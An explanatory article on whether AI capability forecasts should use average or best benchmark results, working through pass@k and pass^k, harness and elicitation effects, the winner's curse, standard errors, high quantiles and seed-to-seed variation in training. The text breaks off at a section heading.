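# Average results and best results as the basis for AI capability forecasts

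## What can be averaged, what can be maximised, and what a forecast is about

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do in the future. Most forecasts extrapolate from AI models' past results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. But a model's results vary from one attempt to the next, and models differ a great deal from one another, so the forecaster has to reduce many results to one number before drawing a trend line. Forecasters usually use either an average or the best result anyone has obtained.

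Average and best results can give a forecast very different starting points. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. By October 2025, the best single run by any model had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) recommends the 29% figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems now. It calls the 57% figure more forward-looking, because if today's models can solve a problem at all, future models are more likely to solve it every time. This prediction is plausible, but only later results can confirm it.

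The 29% is itself a best result, from the best run of the best model. It differs from the 57% in the order of the calculation. The 29% comes from calculating the share of problems solved in each run and then picking the highest share. The 57% comes from picking the best result on each problem, across 127 runs by various models, and then calculating the share solved. On the same set of runs, the second procedure can never give a lower number than the first, and it usually gives a much higher one because different runs solve different problems.

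### Thirty-six attempts by three invented models

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, three models each try four tasks three times. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a task or at a whole benchmark. The table lists the results in the order of the runs, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score of each run | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
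|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 75%, 25%, 25% | 42% | 75% | 0% |
| C | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 25%, 25%, 0% | 17% | 50% | 0% |

*pass@1* is the probability that one attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. Averaging over several runs gives a good estimate of it. Model B succeeded in 5 of its 12 attempts, so its pass@1 is about 42%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most researchers run each task only once and publish the share solved as pass@1. For B, that would give 75% or 25%, depending on luck.

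*pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. B solved tasks 1, 2 and 3 at least once each, so its pass@3 is 75%. *pass^k* is the share of tasks that the model solves in all k attempts. B's pass^3 is 0%, while A's is 50%, because A solves the same two tasks every time. With exactly k runs per task, one can count these shares directly; with more, one averages over every way of choosing k runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the estimator for pass@k. For code, pass@k makes sense because automatic tests can pick out a good attempt among the k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for jobs in which consistency matters.

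Real models behave like Model B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had a pass@1 of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. It could truthfully be described as able to do about nine tenths of the tasks, if one success in 20 runs is enough, or about one tenth, if all 20 must succeed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a higher pass@1 of 66.50% and a much smaller drop from there to its pass^20 of 47.53%.

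Two more statistics pool results from several models. The *record score* is the highest score anyone has reported on a benchmark by a given date, so it depends on what people choose to report. If all three developers publish averages, the record in the example is A's 50%. If B's developer publishes B's first run instead, the record is 75%. The *share ever solved* is the share of tasks that at least one model has solved in at least one recorded run. In the example it is 100%, but only because C, the weakest of the three models, happened to solve task 4 on its second run.

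The choice between average and best for the runs is separate from the choice for the models, and the same 36 attempts will support any of these headline figures:

| Over each model's runs | Over the models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 36% |
| average | best | 50% |
| best whole run | average | 50% |
| best whole run | best | 75% |
| any success, task by task | any success, task by task | 100% |

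A good deal of current practice belongs in the second row. For example, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and plots the mean with its error bar on its public benchmarking pages. It also says its top priority is tracking the state of the art. A trend line through the leaders on such a chart is both average-based and best-based, because it averages each model's runs and then selects the models with the highest averages.

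### Seeds, benchmarks and harnesses

Results also vary at levels the small table leaves out. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and two models that differ only in seed can differ in ability. A laboratory that trains ten small models can average their results or keep only the best model. With the largest models, outsiders normally see one finished version and can't tell whether luck in training affected its results.

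Every percentage so far is an average over tasks, so the forecaster must also decide which tasks to include. In the trials of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8% of its attempts at car-insurance tasks, for an overall figure of 32%. A forecast about shop refunds would start from a very different point than one about office work in general. Forecasters can also combine whole benchmarks into a *capability index*, a single score per model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) test one such index, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the largest part of the differences between models.

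The largest differences in score may come from the *harness*, also called a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an evaluation of an "agent" always tests the harness and the model together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing only the harness makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

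A more extreme case came in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns the same two features and an earlier model. Each of Astra's scores is also the best of six reasoning-effort settings. Across those settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the minimal harness but hardly varied on the other.

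*Elicitation* is the general term for the effort spent on prompts, harness and computing budget to get the best performance out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness, while the best public result with that model was 62.2%, so they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They also note a drawback of using the best public results: the harness almost always differs from one data point to the next, so a rising line mixes better models with better harnesses. Even the best known elicitation may later be improved on. For that reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested larger computing budgets with one simple harness, describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

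A harness can also turn a best-of-several result into a single-attempt result. Suppose a harness has model B attempt each task three times, runs a reliable automatic check and submits an attempt that passes. The system now solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 in what the user sees as a single attempt. B's pass@3 of 75% has become the system's pass@1 without any further training. This works only where a reliable check exists, which is often the case for code but seldom for business correspondence.

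A forecaster can average results across all models or follow only the *frontier models*, those that were the best or among the best when they came out. Pimpale and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a model is on the frontier by date if no earlier model scored higher. A compromise is to use a *high quantile*, a level that nearly all models fall below. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the level that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation do not exceed. They avoid the true maximum because every family of models has freak results, and a single one can move the maximum.

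### Three things one might want to know

Whether a capability forecast should use average or best results depends on what it is about, and people who argue over these forecasts often have different questions in mind.

A forecast can be about how well the next model will do on an ordinary attempt. The result will be a pass@1 on a stated harness, so the natural basis is the pass@1 of the leading models so far on that same harness. A record set by an unusually lucky run is a poor guide, because the luck won't carry over to the next model. The share of problems ever solved might still help, if Epoch AI's reasoning about FrontierMath holds.

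Another question is when any system will first do some particular thing, such as prove a certain theorem or break into a well-defended network. One success anywhere is enough, so the date depends on how many people try, how hard they try and how much money they spend, as well as on the models. A forecast made from average attempts with a plain harness will tend to give too late a date. People who worry about dangerous capabilities mostly care about this question. One reason Pimpale and colleagues give for forecasting the frontier rather than the average model is that frontier models are the most likely to bring new risks.

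Last, a forecast can be about when systems will do a task reliably and cheaply. Reliability is harder to reach than a decent pass@1 suggests. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates cost per success by dividing all spending, including spending on failed attempts, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. If every attempt in the invented table costs $10, a success costs $20 from model A, $24 from B and $60 from C. If a person also checks each attempt for $5, B's cost per success rises to $36. Higher performance sometimes costs less, though. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for about $19,000 and 62.7% for about $26,000.

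Engineers can use the same task to answer different questions as models improve. Anthropic describes how engineers first use tests to answer "Can we do this at all?" and, once the pass rate is high, keep them to answer "Can we still do this reliably?" A model may first complete a task weeks or years before it can do so reliably, and a forecast that doesn't specify which date it means is nearly useless for planning.

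### How to check a forecast

The quick way to test a forecasting method is a *backtest*, which fits the method on older data only and then scores it on what came later. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this with questions posed at past dates whose outcomes are now known, and lets the forecasting system search only material published before each date. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models, ordered by release date, into four groups. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. A backtest gives many results in an afternoon, but the person designing the method has usually seen the later data, and it is hard to forget that data while choosing the curve.

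A *dated forecast*, published before the outcome, doesn't have this problem. But it is slow, and each one yields only a few data points. The forecaster must also specify exactly what is being predicted. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 agents would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. A result of 70% would have been far above the first number and far below the second, so anyone scoring the forecast has to know which harness produced the result.

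The usual measure of error for forecasts of a single number is the *root-mean-square error*, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Suppose a forecaster predicts 50%, 60% and 70% for three benchmarks and the results are 53%, 56% and 82%. The misses are 3, 4 and 12 points, their squares average about 56, and the square root of that is about 7.5 points. This is higher than the plain average miss of 6.3 points because squaring gives the 12-point miss more weight.

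This measure makes no sense for an upper bound, because most results are supposed to fall below the bound, some of them far below. An upper bound is instead tested by its *coverage*, the share of later results that fall at or below the predicted level. Zhang and colleagues aim for 98%. If only 95% of the next period's models fall at or below the bound, the coverage error is minus 3 points. More new models exceeded the bound than the method allowed for, as would happen if the field had moved faster than the older data implied.

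A forecaster can get a small coverage error by always setting the bound at a score of 100%. No model can exceed that bound, so the error will be only plus 2 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use the pinball loss, which penalises the distance between the bound and each result. For a 98% bound, the penalty per point is 49 times as large when the result lies above the bound as when it lies below. A needlessly high bound therefore receives a small penalty for nearly every model, and these add up. Neither score makes a bound comparable with a forecast of the average, because a method that predicts mean scores to within 5 points and a method whose 98% bound holds 98% of the time have succeeded at different tasks.

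## What theory says about means, maxima and high quantiles

Part of the gap between average and best results would exist even if AI models never improved, because as noisy results accumulate, their average settles near the true value while their maximum keeps rising. A forecaster can calculate both effects to work out how much of a rise in scores could come from luck alone.

### The error in an average score

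Suppose an evaluator draws N tasks at random from a large pool and lets a model try each task once. The model succeeds with probability p, and each task scores 1 or 0. The variance of one result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the total has a variance of N × p(1 − p). To get from the total to the mean score, the evaluator divides by N, which divides the variance by N². That leaves p(1 − p)/N, and its square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

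standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

When p is 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true score from 40% to 60%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers to report the standard error next to every score, as other sciences do.

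The 95% rule works well with thousands of tasks, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual error bars are far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred. In the extreme case where a model fails all 30 tasks of a small benchmark, the formula gives an error of zero, even though a model that can solve one task in 20 would fail all 30 about 21% of the time.

Some of the error comes from luck on each attempt (run noise), and some from the evaluator's choice of tasks (task noise), because another draw might have been easier. Let x be the model's long-run success rate on a particular task. Task noise comes from the variation in x between tasks. Miller separates the two with a standard result called the law of total variance. If the evaluator runs each task K times, only the run noise shrinks with K:

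variance of the mean score = ( variance of x + average run variance / K ) / N

Miller works through a case in which every level of difficulty is equally common, so that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6, which gives these standard errors in points:

| Tasks | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
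| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With 100 tasks, an error of 2.9 points remains however many times each task is repeated. For the same number of attempts, new tasks reduce the error more than repeats do. The error from 400 attempts is 2.5 points if each is on a different task, but 3.5 points if 100 tasks are each run four times.

Task noise matters less to a forecaster who follows a single benchmark, because every model is tested on the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores are too high and the trend hardly changes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models question by question and found that run noise usually contributed more than task noise to the difference between two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models that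 score around 50% must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. If the evaluator compares them question by question and averages many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. Repeated runs therefore help such a forecaster more than the table suggests.

Task noise again applies in full when the forecast is about general ability. Miller calculates that even without run noise, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

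Many benchmarks have fewer independent questions than they appear to. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems that were variants of templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the factor for ten variants is about 7.7, and 100 such problems carry roughly as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The measured variance increased by more than this factor because the draw from 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, which made its error unusually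 small. Software tasks from the same code repository are much less alike than problems from the same template. For 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was 9.0 points when the tasks came from two repositories and 7.1 when they were selected at random.

### The best of many noisy results

Suppose ten models all have a true score of 50%, and each measured score contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. In Miller's example, a single run on 400 tasks has about this much run noise. The average of the ten scores will typically be within about 0.6 points of the true score, but the best of the ten will be 53.1% on average.

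The best of m results falls below a given level only if all m do, so the probability of this is the probability for a single result raised to the power m. This determines the distribution of the best result, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for its mean. Chen and Tyler (1999) found an accurate approximation to that mean, which is the level that a single result stays below with probability 0.5264^(1/m). For ten results that probability is 0.938, which corresponds to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of a single result, or 3.1 points here. For 100 results it is 0.9936, or about 2.5 standard deviations.

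| Equally able models | Expected excess of the best, 2 points of noise | The same, 1 point of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

An increase from 10 entrants to 100 therefore looks like 1.9 points of progress, even though the models are no better. The same can happen over time, because a record never falls. If ten equally able models come out every month, the expected record is 1.9 points higher after ten months than after one.

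A constant excess does less harm. If a forecaster takes the best of ten new models each year, every value on the chart is about 3.1 points too high, but the slope of the trend is still right. The slope becomes wrong when the number of new models per year grows or the noise changes. Averaging each model's runs before selecting the best model also reduces the excess. Averaging four runs per model halves the run noise, and the last column of the table shows the result.

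Economists call this effect the *winner's curse*. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated that value. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to a 1971 paper on auctions by Capen and colleagues. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

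The curse weakens as the options' true scores move further apart. With two equally able models and 2 points of noise, the winner's score is on average 1.1 points too high. If their true scores are 4 points apart, the excess is 0.4 points, and at 10 points apart it is close to zero, because the better model nearly always wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for this effect but confirmed its direction. A record that beats the previous one by 15 points is therefore much safer to extrapolate from than one that beats it by 1.

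Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its group. In the simplest version, the forecaster keeps only a share of a model's lead over the group average. That share is the variance of true ability divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If true ability has a standard deviation of 4 points and noise has one of 2 points, the share is 16/20, so a model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points better. If the models are all equally able, the share is zero. Running the winner again also removes the bias, as long as the forecaster uses only the new runs.

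Choosing the best result separately for each task creates many more opportunities for lucky results to inflate the estimate. Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks and estimated the accuracy a user would get by sending each question to the model best suited to it. Choosing the model with the highest observed success rate on each question overstated that accuracy by up to 8.7%. In their analysis, the bias grows with the number of models and is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Their approximation overstates the bias for small groups of models. It puts the best result from ten equally good models 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct figure is 1.54.

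### Two models that both score 50%

Evaluators can estimate a best result without bias if they fix the number of attempts in advance, as pass@k does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* calculates it from n attempts at a task, of which c succeed, with n at least as large as k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n − c failures. The second number divided by the first is the share of choices that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The evaluator repeats this for every task and averages the results.

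The correct formula for the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds averages over every possible choice of five different attempts from the sample. If the true success rate is p, any five independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^5, and the average over all choices has the same expected value. Using the observed success rate of 20% to calculate 1 − 0.8^5 gives 67%, but this method gives too low an estimate on average. It is equivalent to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can appear twice among the five.

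pass@k can be very different for two models with the same pass@1. Let Model D always solve the same half of the tasks and never the other half, and let Model E have a 50% chance on every task. Model F is a more realistic case in between.

| Model | Success rate by task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| E | 50% on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
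| F | mostly near 0% or 100%, some in between | 50% | 82% | 18% |

Ten attempts by Model E all fail with probability 1 in 1,024, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. Model F's success rates on individual questions follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which Wang found to fit those of real models well. Li and colleagues' trials of Qwen3.8-27B allow a rough check. From the model's pass@1 of 51.7%, the curve predicts a pass@20 of about 88% and a pass^20 of about 14%. They measured 89% and 11%.

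If an evaluator runs D and E once on 100 randomly drawn tasks, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. All of D's error is task noise, while all of E's is run noise. More runs on the same tasks would make E's average more precise but not D's. A forecaster who sees only one score for each model can't tell them apart.

Yet D and E might have very different successors. If later models become reliable at what earlier ones managed only sometimes, as Epoch AI expects on FrontierMath, E's successor could approach 100% without learning anything new, while D's would have to learn half the tasks from scratch. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, and there would be some to reward on every task with E but none on half of them with D. This is the theoretical reason to look beyond the mean, but the mathematics can't show that training works this way.

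pass@10 also hides things. If D has a 1-in-1,000 chance on the tasks it seems unable to do, ten attempts will reveal a success on only about 1% of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows three problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. With ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. With 100 attempts, the chance on the hardest problem rises to 39%. Whether Codex "can" solve that problem depends on the number of attempts the forecaster has in mind.

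### When one success means something

A program that answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin gets the same results as Model E. Its pass@10 of 99.9% is no evidence of what it or its successor can do. A best result is informative only if luck and marking errors are unlikely to have produced it.

Suppose that an attempt without any real ability still counts as a success with probability g. The chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − g)^k:

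| Source of false successes | Per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among four options | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Blind guess at a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Blind guess at a six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The faulty grader in the second row adds at most 2 points to an average score. But if a forecaster counts a task as solved when any of 100 attempts is recorded as a success, the same grader makes 87% of impossible tasks look solved. Forecasts based on best results therefore need a much more accurate grader than forecasts based on averages.

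The other extreme consists of problems that nobody can solve by guessing and whose solutions others can check. Wang notes that if a model solved an important open problem, no one would object to a sample size of one. The chance of success was close to zero, so the success is strong evidence. Failures on such problems give the forecaster very little information because everyone expected them. Wang adds that the evaluator should check how the model reached its answer and whether it had memorised the solution. A benchmark of very hard problems must also meet the ordinary statistical standards once the initial surprise is over.

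A verified success proves that one system, with one harness and one budget, could do the task on that occasion. That is enough to resolve a forecast of when any system will first do the task, but forecasting how often ordinary attempts will succeed also requires knowing how many attempts failed.

Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct programs, gained much more from repeated attempts when there was a reliable way to check them. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick a correct program, and 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability.

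The same caution applies to the claim in the subtitle of Fowler and colleagues' paper that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The figure is the average cut in errors if a perfect, free judge picks the best answer from several attempts by all the models. One of the 16 benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is multiple-choice, so such a judge would also pick some lucky guesses. Choosing only the best model for each question, with selection bias removed, cuts errors by 54%.

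Best results are hardest to interpret when readers don't know how many attempts were made. In the example above, a reader who knows that a score is the best of ten can correct for it by subtracting 3.1 points. But if a developer privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, readers have no reason to subtract anything.

### High quantiles

The best model's expected percentile in the population rises with the number of models sampled. On average, the best of ten is at about the 91st percentile and the best of 100 is at about the 99th, so comparing them means comparing different points in the distribution. A high quantile, such as the 98th percentile, is the same point however many models there are. In the example with a true score of 50% and 2 points of noise, it is 54.1% whether there are 10, 100 or 10,000 entrants.

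A single extremely high score also barely changes the 98th percentile. Adding one to a list of 1,000 scores moves the percentile up by only about one place in the ranking.

Estimating a high quantile requires many models. With only ten, there is an 82% chance that none exceeds the true 98th percentile, so the data contain almost no direct information about it and the forecaster depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Even with a large sample, the standard error of a 98th percentile is about 2.9 times that of the mean if scores follow a normal distribution. That larger error is acceptable when a forecaster studies thousands of openly available models, but the few companies at the frontier release too few models in a year for anyone to estimate a 98th percentile from those models alone.

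A high quantile still includes some luck. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and noise has a standard deviation of 2. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and their 98th percentile is 9.2 points above the average instead of 8.2. This 1-point excess stays the same as the number of entrants grows, so it distorts a trend less than the excess in a record does.

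The largest assumption concerns which models are in the population. If hobbyists publish 900 weak variants of old models alongside 100 serious ones, the 98th percentile drops from about the second-best model to about the twentieth-best, although the best models haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by comparing models with similar amounts of training computation. They still describe their boundary as applying to the observed models, and note that the true limit could be higher if a strong family of models is underrepresented. A new training method could also raise the performance attainable with the same computation, which forecasters would notice only afterwards, from the coverage error.

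## Training experiments with many seeds and small models

Luck also affects results during training. The random seed sets the starting values of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and often the order of the training examples. Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times with different seeds and compare the spread of results with the results of larger models. A forecaster can then check whether the average or the best small-model result better predicted how the larger models performed.

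### Results that split into successes and failures

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, then tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on length 40. At each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

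At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that failed almost completely. The share of successful seeds and their average score mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped from near zero to high at one size. Researchers who train one model per size are likely to see such a jump and may wrongly conclude that smaller models can't learn the skill.

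This invented example has 20 seeds per size, and every unsuccessful seed scores 0%:

| Model size | Successful seeds | Score of each successful seed | Median seed | Mean of all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| Medium | 8 | 75% | 0% | 30% |
| Large | 18 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean score for the medium size is 8/20 × 75%, or 30%, but each medium model scores either 75% or 0%. The mean combines the chance that training succeeds with the score after a success, and these can change at different rates. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters must predict both.

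In the example, a straight line through the best scores at the first two model sizes predicts 90% for the large model, which is right for 18 of the 20 seeds. A line through the means at those sizes predicts 57%. The example favors forecasts from the best seed, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of forecast. But they found that the first successes came at sizes well below those at which most seeds succeeded, so the best seed was an earlier sign of success than the typical one.

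A forecaster needs many seeds to get that warning. If 5% of seeds succeed, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 14% with three seeds and 40% with ten.

The counting models show the risk of relying on the best seed alone. As Zhao and colleagues made the models wider, the mean score fell and then recovered. The successful seeds kept improving throughout, and the mean fell only because fewer seeds succeeded. A forecaster who looked only at the best seeds would not have seen that an ordinary training run was becoming less likely to work.

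In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. The example questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, and the test showed which rule the model trained from each of 80 seeds had learned. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also have been about 70%, even though no six-layer model would have scored near that.

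Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models, without training them from scratch. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and continued its training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 seeds split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more. With the same mixture, all the seeds of a model three times as large scored around 25% or above. Since guessing gives 25% on this exam, success mostly meant learning to answer in the required format. The small model's better seeds did predict the larger model's performance, but the skill was modest.

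Sceptics have argued that skills only seem to appear suddenly because answers are marked all-or-nothing. Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct answers, and the models still fell into separate groups. But the distribution of training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text like its training data, had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds. The mean loss is therefore a fair summary even when the mean score for one skill isn't.

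Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Only some seeds learned this at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier in training on average, so a small model that fails may need more training. The main test used a single prompt, however. When the researchers tried several prompts for the copying task, they listed only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models as solving all of them.

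### What averaging improves

Developers more often use small models to choose between options, such as two collections of training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. They stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. They scored each model by its average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one.

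Ranking the models with 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. The researchers also fitted curves through several model sizes and extrapolated them, but none of the eight versions they tried did better than ranking the small models for the same amount of computation.

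The design mixes averages and best results. Magnusson and colleagues averaged over benchmarks, and at the largest size also over three seeds, before picking the better collection. Each prediction used small models with only one seed per collection. The 80% figure therefore shows that ordinary single runs carry useful information, but not how much averaging small models over several seeds would add.

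A calculation gives an idea of the possible gain. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores at the largest size could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Suppose one collection is truly 2 points better than another and the seeds vary by that much, with normally distributed results:

| Comparison | Chance of picking the worse collection |
|---|---|
| One seed each | 24% |
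| Best of three seeds each | 17% |
| Average of three seeds each | 11% |

The average is more reliable because it uses all three results, while the best-of-three comparison ignores the two lower ones. This advantage depends on the noise being bell-shaped. When results split into two groups, a few seeds may give a misleading average, and the researcher should look at the individual scores.

Averaging over extra seeds takes a lot of compute. Averaging over checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, takes less. Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the score of a model with 1 billion parameters varied by 1.7 points on one science benchmark over its last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting values and ten with different orders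 of the data. The benchmarks on which those models differed most were largely the ones on which the last checkpoints of a single run differed most.

Heineman and colleagues then averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. In one test they ranked text collections with models of 60 million parameters, as in *DataDecide*. In another they fitted curves to small models and predicted the results of a model with 13 billion parameters:

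| Prediction | Final checkpoint | Averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order, average of 30 benchmarks | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Error for the 13-billion model, average of 30 benchmarks | 1.03% | 0.86% |
| Error, average of 6 mathematics benchmarks | 11.33% | 2.30% |
| Error, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.46% | 3.85% |
| Error, HumanEval (programming) | 7.71% | 8.85% |

The errors are percentages of the true value. Averaging reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. If averaging were equally likely to raise or lower the error on each benchmark, and the benchmarks were independent, 20 or more improvements would happen about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a general benefit is moderate. The forecasts were also all for a single large model.

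These figures are based on the probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte, not the share of questions it got right. In a separate comparison, Heineman and colleagues found that this choice of measure had a larger effect than averaging. Results from models with 150 million parameters put 77.0% of pairs in the right order with ordinary scores and 83.7% with bits per byte. Ordinary scores are hard to use when small models fail nearly every question, because scores near zero don't show which model is closer to a first success.

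Averaging a training run's checkpoints can't remove the variation caused by its random seed. If a model never learned to add long numbers because of an unlucky seed, its last checkpoints will all fail at the task, and averaging them will only give a more precise score for that run.

### Benchmarks that follow no simple curve

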